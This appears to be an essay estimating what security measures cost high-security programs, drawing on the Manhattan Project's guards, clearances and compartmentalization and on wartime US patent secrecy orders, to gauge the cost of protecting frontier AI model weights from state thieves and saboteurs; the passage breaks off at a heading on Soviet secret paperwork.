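# What Security Has Cost High-Security Programs, and What It Would Cost Frontier AI

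## What counts as security spending and how it slows work

High-security programs are projects whose owners expect spies, thieves or saboteurs to target them. Examples include nuclear weapons laboratories, nuclear power plants, classified defence contracts and the networks that move money between banks. Their owners spend money on guards, fences, background investigations and computer security. These protections also slow the work, because people get less done when they have to wait for permission and can't talk freely with colleagues.

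Both security spending and the slowdown it causes now matter to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Such a company most needs to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of that report, puts both companies at or slightly below level three of five on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. Security at that level is enough against routine attacks but not against a state such as China. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal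 also reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, complained that the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk.

To match the two, somebody would have to know what adequate protection costs, and no AI project can yet supply that figure. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says staff ran workloads in prototypes of the company's main workflows under extreme security "to test what productivity cost they'll incur", but it gives no result. In May, the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. Until someone publishes a measurement of what security costs an AI project, the only record comes from older programs. They are an imperfect guide, but RAND has also looked outside AI, drawing lessons for AI security from the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

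### Direct cost and slowdown

If a laboratory has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them are guards, investigators and computer security staff, its direct security share is 10%. This is the share of a program's total budget or staff devoted to protection. The other 900 employees do the laboratory's actual work, but security rules make them less productive. The output lost this way is the slowdown. If the 900 produce only as much as 720 people would in an open laboratory, the slowdown is 20%.

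Some of that loss comes from waiting. A security clearance is a government's permission to see secret information, granted after a background investigation, and a new employee cannot do the job until it arrives. The Joint Security Commission (1994), a panel that reported to the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, found a contractor that needed to move 170 employees onto a contract for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All 170 already had clearances recorded in a shared government database, but the agency asked each for a new personal history statement and judged every case afresh. After six months it had processed 32 people. At that pace, processing all 170 would have taken about two years and eight months.

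Some of the slowdown comes from compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires. This limits what any one spy can steal, but it also means that two teams can solve the same problem without knowing it, and that someone who could answer a question may never hear it. For AI companies, compartmentalization could be a greater burden than guarding model weights. Weights can be kept in one place, but RAND points out that algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress) are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. To protect them, a company has to restrict who talks to whom.

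*implications of the ai security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, describes how strict security would affect a researcher's work. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool, and again when a false alarm locked their workspace. Some experiments would become impossible because their output might reveal too much about the weights. Researchers could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. They might also lose the use of the newest models as assistants, a loss that would grow as those models got better at research. These are one insider's predictions, and the essay doesn't quantify them. It still says companies should accept these burdens.

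Almost none of this cost would show up in a security budget. The Joint Security Commission's chapter *Understanding Security Costs* compares the cost of security to an iceberg. The visible part is direct charges for labour, equipment and facilities, along with indirect charges that contractors bill as overhead, such as guards who cover several programs. The hidden part is inefficiency and lost opportunities, which the commission thought "may be very large indeed". For example, when an engineer is waiting for a clearance, the accounts show only an ordinary salary. The commission also describes a West Coast defence firm whose staff had to change planes on every trip to a site near Boston, so that nobody would connect the firm with the site. The firm presumably recorded the extra fare as travel and the lost hours as ordinary working time.

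A count of security spending can also miss staff who move to security work temporarily. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to make its systems harder to steal from or sabotage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. The time those engineers spent on protection belongs in the direct share, whichever department paid them. The features they did not build are what the company gave up for that work, so also counting them as slowdown would be double counting. The slowdown is the effect on everyone else's work, for instance that of researchers whose computing clusters now blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

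### The arithmetic

Call the direct share *s* and the slowdown *d*, both as fractions. On a fixed budget, a program that spends *s* on protection has 1 − *s* left for its work, and that work yields only 1 − *d* of what it otherwise would. So output falls to

(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

of its unprotected level, and a task of fixed size takes

1 / [(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

times as long. With *s* = 10% and *d* = 20%, output is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, as in the laboratory above, where 1,000 people did the work of 720. A project that would have taken 24 months takes 24 / 0.72, or about 33.

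If the owner can increase the budget by 11%, the laboratory can hire guards without cutting its original workforce. The direct share then adds expense but no delay, and the same project takes 24 / 0.8 = 30 months. Slowdown is harder to offset with money, because any additional researchers also need clearances, work under the same rules, and could leak. The Apollo essay similarly points out that a company that stops trusting outside software tools and hires many engineers to rebuild them has also hired many people who could plant a flaw.

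The formula treats slowdown as constant throughout a project, but a wait at the start adds a fixed delay. Six months spent waiting for a building adds six months to the project, however productive people are once they move in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on items that cause such waits. It is a draft standard for Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its premise is that suitable facilities and hardware need years of planning and can't be added at short notice.

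### When protection saves time

Security that slows a project can still make it finish sooner on average if the risk of sabotage is serious. If the 24-month project, without protection, has a 50% chance of an attack that sets it back 12 months, its expected length is 24 + 0.5 × 12 = 30 months. If protection cuts that chance to 10%, the expected setback shrinks from 6 months to 1.2, but the work itself takes longer. The table shows the results for these invented numbers.

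| Case | Length with no attack (months) | Expected length (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| *s* = 10%, *d* = 20%, fixed budget | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| *s* = 10%, *d* = 5%, fixed budget | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| *d* = 20%, budget grows to cover *s* | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| *d* = 5%, budget grows to cover *s* | 25.3 | 26.5 |

The guards cost the same in every protected row, so whether they save time depends on the slowdown. They save time only if the slowdown is below about 7.4% on a fixed budget, or about 16.7% if the budget can grow. This is a problem because nobody's accounts include the slowdown.

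Protection saves time if it adds fewer months than it removes from the expected setback. In the table, it cuts the risk of a 12-month setback by 40 percentage points, so it can add at most 4.8 months. The result depends heavily on how likely an attack is without protection. If that risk were 20% instead of 50%, the limit would fall to 1.2 months. A 10% direct share on a fixed budget adds 2.7 months before any slowdown, so protection would then add more time than it saves.

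For AI, nobody knows that starting probability, so anyone who puts 50% into the formula is guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but noted that research casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because thieves have every reason to keep quiet.

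Theft needs a slightly different calculation from sabotage, because copying a file reduces its owner's lead without delaying the owner's work. Suppose the project is 12 months ahead of a rival, and a theft would wipe out whatever lead remains. Without protection, a 50% chance of theft leaves an expected lead of 6 months. With protection on a fixed budget and a slowdown of 20%, the project uses up 9.3 months of its lead, and the expected lead falls to about 2.4 months. At a slowdown of 5%, the expected lead is about 7.1 months. As with sabotage, protection that slows work heavily can lose more of the lead than the expected loss from theft, while effective protection that slows work only slightly preserves most of it.

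An owner who fears that a thief would strip out a model's safeguards may accept almost any delay to prevent theft. But the measures that stop theft do not necessarily stop sabotage. The Apollo essay argues that a company can restrict outgoing traffic fairly easily, since weights run to terabytes and most experimental results are small. Incoming traffic is harder to restrict because training needs large amounts of outside data, and a saboteur can hide something in it. A project could accept all the delay that comes with preventing theft and still lose 12 months to sabotage.

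### Why shares are hard to compare

Much of the historical record consists of direct shares, and two programs that both report "3% on security" may have little in common. The simplest trouble is the denominator. Take an invented company that spends $30 million a year on security:

| Denominator | Amount | Security share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (buildings and machines) | $3 billion | 1% |
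| Revenue | $1.5 billion | 2% |
| Operating budget | $1 billion | 3% |
| IT budget | $150 million | 20% |

All four shares are correct, but only the share of the operating budget comes close to what the formula needs, and even that can mislead when one input dominates spending. The Joint Security Commission found that labour made up 60 to 80% of what contractors billed to security. If a tenth of an AI company's staff work on security, but wages are only a fifth of the budget and computing takes the rest, security wages come to 2% of spending. But 10% is the more accurate value for *s* if the company is short of researchers.

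The numerator, security spending, is just as hard to measure. The US congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office tried to add up what the government had spent in 1992 on protecting classified information. Its report, *Classified Information* (1993), identified a little over $350 million, mostly for clearances, and billions more spent on safeguarding information, people and property in general. How much of those billions went to protecting classified information depends on who categorizes the spending. Officials had for years treated such costs as impossible to quantify, according to the *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system.

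Security spending figures can also overstate what protection against spies costs. A company with no secrets still locks its doors and guards expensive equipment, so only spending beyond that ordinary security should count. Program accounts seldom separate the two.

The Joint Security Commission reviewed several surveys that tried to measure the hours contractors' employees spent filling in clearance questionnaires and escorting visitors. The surveys largely failed, partly because contractors were not required to answer. A proper tracking system would have cost one government organization's contractors about $12 million to set up and $8 million a year to run. The commission concluded that "no one has a good handle on what security really costs". Industry averages are particularly suspect because 10 to 20 percent of the contractors doing classified work accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the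 security costs.

Comparisons of security spending also need to account for the adversary. A bank mostly worries about criminals who want money and will go elsewhere if the work gets too hard, while a weapons laboratory faces a foreign intelligence service that wants one particular thing and can spend years trying to get it. The commission's figures ran from under 1% of operating costs for unclassified programs to, by one manager's estimate, 40% for a program whose existence was secret. Applying a low share from an organization with weaker adversaries would understate the cost of defending against a state.

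Security's share of spending also can't tell us whether the protection worked. The detour on the way to Boston raised that program's costs, but it isn't clear that the detour fooled anyone. A program that spent 1% on security and reported no losses may have had excellent guards, no serious enemy, or a thief it never noticed. Theft of a file is especially hard to rule out, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

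## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the uranium and plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The Army ran all of this through its Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves. The project cost about $2 billion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak.

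The Manhattan Project is useful for estimating the cost of defending an AI project because of the adversaries its leaders expected. They assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union, then an American ally, would eventually learn of the work and try to steal from it or sabotage it.

### How the security system worked

Scientists began keeping uranium research secret before the Army took over the work in 1942. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, traces the first attempt to 1939, when refugee physicists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. Most had agreed by 1940. In June of that year, a new government research agency took charge of the uranium work. It classified sensitive material, required clearances and compartmentalized information.

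The Manhattan District's first security office, the Protective Security Section, dated from mid-1942 and handled clearances, plant protection and classified papers. It had no counterintelligence staff of its own and relied on Major John Lansdale, a trial lawyer from Cleveland who ran a half-clandestine group out of the Pentagon. Lansdale had an officer in each regional Army command who reported to him instead of the regional general. In late 1943 the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to the regional commands. Groves did not want to lose control of it, so he moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District and set up a dedicated detachment of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC).

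*CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016) reports that the detachment began with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents and grew over the next year to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents. Its agents worked from Oak Ridge and 11 branch offices around the country. Some guarded the leading scientists and also drove them. Others worked undercover, including one who was a hotel clerk for more than two years.

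The number of guards grew faster than the number of agents. Oak Ridge had two guards on 1 February 1943 and 1,000 by the end of that summer, according to the Manhattan District's own history. A river protected the site on three sides, and armed guards patrolled a fence on the fourth. Los Alamos had two rings of fence. The Department of Energy's *Military Police* describes the inner one as nine and a half feet high, with an alarm and 159 floodlights. The military police there had no clearances, so they could enter the area they guarded only when escorting a visitor. They started with 134 horses, but mounted patrols proved impractical and ended in January 1944.

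New employees went through a background check, which could take several weeks. Tagg puts the number of investigations at 400,000, more than three times the peak workforce, presumably because so many workers came and went. Groves was willing to overrule the results. The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose to direct Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes and had former Communists in his family. In June 1943, an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that he might still be connected with the party. Three weeks later, Groves ordered his clearance "without delay" because he considered Oppenheimer essential. His rule for all such decisions was that "speed of accomplishment was paramount", so the project accepted a greater risk of spies to limit delays from clearance.

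Censors read all the mail in and out of Los Alamos. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, got into trouble for sending his wife coded puzzles. Elsewhere, security staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, looking for anything that might reveal the project. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related materials. Groves had worried that such a request might do more harm than good. Compliance was voluntary, and several Tennessee newspapers printed a remark by the head of the state's draft service about secret work on a weapon that might end the war.

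Most workers did not know what they were making. Managers at one Oak Ridge plant gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and its product. To limit what suppliers could learn, the District split orders for raw materials among several firms and told equipment makers not to manufacture and assemble an item in the same place.

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". District regulations put employees in small teams that could not discuss one another's work. A June 1943 agreement allowed Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory to exchange only information that would benefit work at both places, and only through people the agreement named. It barred exchanges about production reactors, weapons and the timetable. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. If a scientist needed information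 the agreement did not cover, project leaders had to apply to the district engineer or to Groves.

### What the guards and agents cost

The staffing figures are scattered and come from different dates, but they are enough to bound the share of the workforce that worked directly on security. The total workforce is easier to estimate than the security staff. The Manhattan District counted 120,000 contractor employees at the peak, and its highest authorized military strength adds about 7,000, for a total of roughly 127,000.

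In the table, the low column contains only recorded staff. The high column adds deliberately generous guesses for groups whose numbers are missing.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC detachment | 309 | 309 | Recorded, about 1944 |
| Military police, Los Alamos | 495 | 495 | Recorded wartime high |
| Military police, Oak Ridge and Hanford | 124 | 380 | One company each, usually 62 to 190 soldiers |
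| Oak Ridge guard force | 1,000 | 1,000 | Recorded, summer 1943 |
| Plant operators' own guards, Oak Ridge | 0 | 3,000 | Guess: 1,000 at each of three plant areas |
| Civilian guards, Hanford | 0 | 1,000 | Guess: as many as Oak Ridge |
| Background investigators | 0 | 1,300 | Guess: three days for each of 400,000 checks, over three years |
| Total | 1,928 | 7,484 | |
| Share of 127,000 | 1.5% | 5.9% | |

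The true figure is almost certainly above 1.5%, since that total leaves out Hanford's civilian guards. Hanford certainly had some. In *Francis McHale's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a civilian security man recalls arriving in May 1943, and the museum says he came to set up the site's police protection. Even the high total omits the staff of the Office of Censorship and any clerks who handled secret papers for contractors. But a 10% share seems unlikely, because it would require about 5,000 more people on top of guesses that are already generous.

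On 31 December 1946, Oak Ridge had 619 guards, military police and town police, equal to 2.2% of the 28,737 people employed on the site. This percentage needs no guessing because both counts are from the same day. It again excludes the plant operators' guards, but it includes 153 police who also directed traffic and investigated ordinary crime, work that any town of 42,000 people would need.

Military police probably made up a much larger share of personnel at Los Alamos than at the factories. The Army eventually allotted 3,956 officers and enlisted personnel to the detachment there, and the 495 military police would be an eighth of that number. The allotment excludes civilian scientists, who would lower the share, but even with as many civilians as soldiers it would still be about 6%. A frontier AI company resembles Los Alamos more than it does a uranium plant with tens of thousands of machine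 operators, so the project-wide average may be the wrong one to use.

In money, the share is smaller. At the end of 1946 the District estimated that Oak Ridge's civilian guards and police cost $823,818 a year in pay and some supplies. There were 396 of them, which comes to about $2,080 each. If everyone in the table cost that much, and the peak force served for three full years, the total would be:

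- Low: 1,928 × $2,080 × 3 = about $12 million, or 0.6% of $2 billion
- High: 7,484 × $2,080 × 3 = about $47 million, or 2.3% of $2 billion

These totals are too high in that they use the peak force for all three years, and too low in that they assume officers and investigators earned the same as guards. They also leave out fences, alarms and buildings, though the guard and police buildings at Oak Ridge cost only $131,034. Security's share of spending is less than half its share of staff because so much of the $2 billion was spent on factories and materials.

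### Whether the towns count as security

Oak Ridge did not exist before 1942. The Army bought nearly 60,000 acres of farmland and built a town there that became the fifth largest in Tennessee. Some of the bills survive in the District's history:

| Item at Oak Ridge | Cost |
|---|---|
| Roads, streets, bridges and parking | $8.7 million |
| Water supply | $8.3 million |
| Sewers | $6.0 million |
| Total | $23.0 million |

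These three items come to 1.2% of the whole project's cost, about twice the low estimate for guards and agents everywhere. Housing, schools and a hospital would add to that. Because of the isolation, the District also subsidized buses from as far as 90 miles away. Between February 1945 and December 1946, the bus system took in about $3.5 million and paid out nearly $10 million. Counting all of this as security can make the Manhattan Project's security share several times as large.

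Most of this cost should not count as a security cost, because the site requirements suggest that the Army would have built in the countryside even if nobody had wanted to steal or sabotage anything. The plants needed up to 150,000 kilowatts of electricity and 370,000 gallons of water a minute. The planned reactor needed at least four miles of clear land around it in case of a radiation accident. The planners also rejected two sites near Chicago because they were too small, and did not mention spies. Once the plants were in the countryside, the workers needed somewhere to live.

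Security did affect the choice in other ways. The planners wanted a site between the Allegheny and Rocky Mountains, out of reach of coastal attacks and most air raids. They liked having ridges between the plants, partly for security and partly for safety, and they bought all the land outright because they wanted tight control. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site* lists keeping workers apart from the general population as one reason to build a town, along with a lack of housing and poor roads. Some fraction of the $23 million could reasonably be charged to security, and charging half would add about 0.6 percentage points to the money share.

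### Whether secrecy delayed the bomb

Groves did not accept that compartmentalization hurt the project. He wrote afterwards that it "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". His claim has some merit, since scientists do get distracted by interesting problems and the Army wanted a bomb by a particular route. But Groves was defending his own policy and offered no comparison with a laboratory that worked differently.

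Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the bomb from the start, made the boldest claim on the other side. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he told a congressional committee after the war. He said compartmentalization had stopped scientists from realizing they could make enough uranium-235, the light form of uranium, for a bomb, because the necessary facts were in different compartments and nobody put them together.

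If that were right, the work would have taken 44 months without the delay instead of 62. The 62 months run from June 1940, when the uranium work came under compartmentalization, to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Spread evenly over that period, the delay amounts to a slowdown of 29%, several times any plausible direct share.

Szilard's figure of 18 months is doubtful, and is best read as one participant's upper limit. The insight he described must have come by June 1942, when President Roosevelt approved the plan that became the Manhattan Project. The delay therefore happened under the civilian agency, mostly while the United States was still at peace, and it doesn't show how much Groves's stricter rules delayed the work. Having the insight sooner would not necessarily have produced the bomb 18 months sooner either, because somebody still had to persuade the government to pay for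 enormous factories, which would have been difficult in 1940. Szilard was also campaigning against military control of atomic research when he testified. On another occasion he said that compartmentalization had not been very successful, because "significant matters gradually leak through anyway". If so, they presumably leaked to colleagues as well.

Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos in 1943 after about a month. He wrote that the security policy depressed him and amounted to doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". His account is better evidence than Szilard's in one respect, because he wrote it at the time and gave up the job over the policy. The laboratory also lost his work. But he did not name any delay, and a month was too short for him to see one.

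The milder complaints, from people who stayed, are more convincing. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more people be exempt from compartmentalization because he worried that problems were taking longer to solve. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, thought the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. Within weeks of those rules taking effect, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were unhappy with the links between Los Alamos and the other laboratories. All of these men wanted the project to succeed and had nothing obvious to gain by complaining. Many of the British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought compartmentalization already made efficient work impossible, but they were less neutral because the Americans were using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

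James Franck, another senior physicist on the project, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but added that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. His testimony about these losses deserves some weight because he accepted that secrecy was necessary, though like everyone except Szilard, he gave no figure.

Los Alamos was run more openly than the rest of the project. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists with white badges could hear about the laboratory's progress and main problems. Groves believed in compartmentalization more than anyone, but he let this exception stand at the laboratory where he most needed new ideas, which suggests that even he recognized compartmentalization would hinder the work there. We can't tell how much time the colloquium saved, because there was no comparable laboratory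 without one.

Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge. Feynman said in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, that workers at the plant were handling enriched uranium without knowing that a fairly small amount, dissolved in water, could start a chain reaction. The Army had not told them what the material was for, so they could not see the danger. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant's engineers changed their designs. Feynman was recalling this 30 years later and liked a good story, but he was describing his own trip. If he was right, compartmentalization not only slowed the work but also raised the chance of an accident that could have set the project back by months, as sabotage might have.

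Security also affected ordinary workers. The Manhattan District struggled with absenteeism and people quitting when labour was very scarce. It could not tell employees how much their work mattered, as other war plants could, and its personnel history lists this among the effects of security. The District's recruiters had top priority under the government's wartime labour system, so they could replace many of the people who left, but each replacement needed a background check.

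The testimony makes it very likely that compartmentalization slowed the scientific work, but it doesn't show by how much. There is no comparison group for the bomb project, as there is for wartime secrecy orders on patents. The project still went from presidential approval to a working bomb in a little over three years, so the slowdown was not crippling. But the project had nearly unlimited money and first call on labour, which would have hidden a good deal of inefficiency.

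### The leaks and spies it caught, and those it missed

The security staff were busy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that follows government secrecy, summarized the District's declassified security volume. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* gives these totals:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| General subversion investigations | More than 1,000 |
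| Classified information reaching unauthorized people | More than 1,500 |
| Suspected espionage | About 100 |
| Suspected sabotage | About 200 |

Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the "devastating energy" in uranium-235, which they compared unfavourably with the power of God. The source was a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. These totals measure how much the agents investigated, not how much got out, because they leave out any spy the agents never noticed.

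The agents did catch some spies. In early 1943 they and the FBI found that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California, were passing information through local Communists to the Soviet consulate. The laboratory fired the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and put them in harmless jobs where it could watch them. Less than a year later another Berkeley scientist met Soviet officials and told them about the reactor work. In April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent in Chicago who had recruited several employees of the laboratory there. One of them, an Army reserve officer, had taken highly classified papers with him when he was posted to northern Canada. Security officers found the papers in his baggage and sent him to the Pacific. In most of these cases, the Soviets already had the information by the time anyone acted.

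The worst losses came from Los Alamos, despite its two fences and mail censors. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed on material through his relatives, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also gave the Soviets information about the bomb, but the government never prosecuted him. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the project's agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos only in late summer 1945, after the war. British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until 1950.

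The Manhattan Project's security staff thought they had protected its secrets. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the official history that credits prompt investigation with having "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The page also praises the agents' skill, and whoever wrote it presumably believed it. An AI company that has found and expelled several intruders could easily conclude, in the same way, that the ones it hasn't found took nothing substantial.

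Fences and guards could do little about these three men, because all of them had permission to be there. There is little evidence that Oppenheimer's colloquium was to blame. Fuchs was a physicist working on the bomb and would have known a great deal about it under almost any rules. Compartmentalization limits what a spy can take only if the spy's job doesn't require the most valuable secrets. Better clearance checks might have helped more, although Groves had decided that he could not always wait for them or act on their results.

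The record against Germany and Japan looks much better. Project leaders found no evidence of German espionage during the war, and the bomb came as a surprise to Japan. Even most members of Congress did not know about the project, although they were voting the money for it. But as far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan made little effort to penetrate the project, while the Soviet Union, the one state that tried hard and had sympathizers inside, got the information it wanted.

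### Sabotage

Groves wanted to hear immediately about any suspected sabotage. Agents investigated every fire, accident and equipment failure without an obvious ordinary cause, but never confirmed a case of enemy sabotage. At Oak Ridge, someone drove nails through the covering of underground cables that supplied the gaseous diffusion plant, one of the uranium plants. Investigators never found the culprit, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. When the first large magnets at another uranium plant failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. They blamed the manufacturer's poor cleanliness.

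Enemy action stopped any of the plants only once, on 10 March 1945, when a Japanese balloon carrying bombs hit a power line in Washington State. It was one of many that Japan had released to drift across the Pacific. It had not been aimed at Hanford, and no guard could have stopped it. The surge tripped the safety devices on Hanford's three reactors and shut them down briefly, but the bombs did not go off.

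The security system probably deserves little credit for the lack of sabotage. Germany and Japan apparently did not know where the plants were or what they did, so they had no reason to attack them. Secrecy may deserve some credit for that, but the guards and inspections were never tested. The Soviet Union did know about the project and had people inside it. But the bomb was meant for use against the Soviet Union's own enemies, and the Soviets wanted a copy of the design, which they could get without damaging anything. A frontier AI project could not count on the same restraint from a rival that wanted it to fail.

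## Two measurements of secrecy: wartime American patents and Soviet paperwork

The cost of secrecy can't be reliably estimated from the complaints of Manhattan Project scientists, but two economic historians have since measured it where records allow. Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared American inventions that the government kept secret during the Second World War with inventions it considered keeping secret but did not. Mark Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, counted the files that a branch of the Soviet secret police produced just to keep track of its secret papers.

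Gross measured lost diffusion, meaning inventions that outsiders made late or never made because they didn't know about an earlier, secret one. Harrison measured lost internal time, which an organization's own staff spend on secrecy instead of their real work. Only lost internal time belongs in the slowdown, and Harrison's figure needs converting before it can be included.

### What a secrecy order did

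In July 1940 Congress authorized the US Patent Office to order an invention kept secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. The inventor then could not tell anyone about the invention without permission, and got no patent because the office stopped examining the application. From 1941, breaking an order could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors had no right of appeal, though they could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later.

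Patent examiners sent any application that seemed to bear on defence to a special office, where technical staff from four agencies reviewed it. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but lifting an order early required all four to agree and took two to six months. One official admitted in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place.

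The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. Orders were far more common in some fields. In radar, 38% of the applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents had been under an order, and the share reached 61% in the peak year. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his study because they stayed secret long after the war.

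### How Gross found a comparison group

Comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones is misleading because the reviewers chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations in later patents as typical patents from the same field and year. That comparison alone would suggest that secrecy helps ideas spread.

Gross got around this by using the mass lifting of the orders. An application from 1940 could spend five years under secrecy, but one from 1945 only a few months. Orders delayed the average 1940 patent by about two and a half years and the average 1945 patent by no measurable amount. If secrecy holds back later inventors, the secret patents of 1940 should compare worse with their contemporaries than the secret patents of 1945 do with theirs. The effect of long secrecy is the difference between those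 two gaps:

(*S*₁₉₄₅ − *C*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *C*₁₉₄₀)

Here *S* is the share of secret patents that at least one later patent cites, and *C* is the same share for the 13,131 patents that went through the same secrecy review but were cleared. Gross compared patents in the same technical class and filing year, and adjusted for grant year. He found secrecy orders for 8,475 applications in the archives of three agencies, about three quarters of the true total. The orders he missed would make his estimates too small, because he treated those patents as never secret.

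The method fails if reviewers became more selective during the war, since the secret patents of 1945 would then be better inventions to begin with. But reviewers ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they saw in 1941 and 40% in 1945, which suggests that they became less selective, if anything.

### What happened to the secret inventions

The clearest results are for firms and inventors without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime agency for funding research. About 86% of their patents were cited at least once. The table shows how much more or less likely their secret patents were to be cited than patents that reviewers had cleared.

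| Year of application | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1940 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | +6.4 |

The gap swung by 12.9 points between 1940 and 1945, which Gross describes as nearly 15% because 12.9 is 15% of 86. The data would fit any swing from about 4 to 22 points. The estimate also applies only to this group. Across all patents the swing was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and patents from government contractors showed no loss.

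Contractors may have avoided the damage because they could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers. If so, sharing within a trusted circle prevented most of the damage. But contractors, unlike other firms, also had the government as a customer, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Several checks support the result for the other firms. Long secrecy reduced citations from other inventors but not from the owner's later patents, as one would expect if the owner still knew about the invention. Owners seldom cite themselves, though, so the study could have missed a small effect on their citations. Because the citation records start only in 1947, Gross also traced new technical words. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents from 1940 appeared less often in later titles than other new words did, but those from secret patents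 of 1943 and 1944 appeared more often.

The loss seems to have been mostly a delay. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but this advantage faded. Gross writes in a summary for general readers that the policy may have wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention, which is too strong a claim for an effect that does not show up in the full sample. The fields with the most secrecy orders were also growing quickly before and after the war, so the damage to American invention as a whole may have been small. Gross says nobody can settle this with his data, because there was no comparable set of fields without the policy.

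Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Du Pont is only one firm, and its customers may have been able to buy something similar elsewhere.

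Some firms stopped patenting in the affected fields. A firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been ordered secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with almost no orders, allowing for how often each had patented before the war. The difference was still 25 points in the late 1950s. It was largest for small firms, and contractors showed no clear change. The affected firms may have stopped inventing in those fields or may only have stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms would have reacted more if firms had just switched to trade secrets. Either way, the firms were responding to the loss of their patents and sales, and such losses would matter less to a project with a guaranteed sponsor.

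The secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Words from secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. But this is little evidence that the orders stopped spies. The atomic bomb was also missing from public books until August 1945, even though the Soviet Union was already receiving information about it.

### How Soviet offices tracked their secrets

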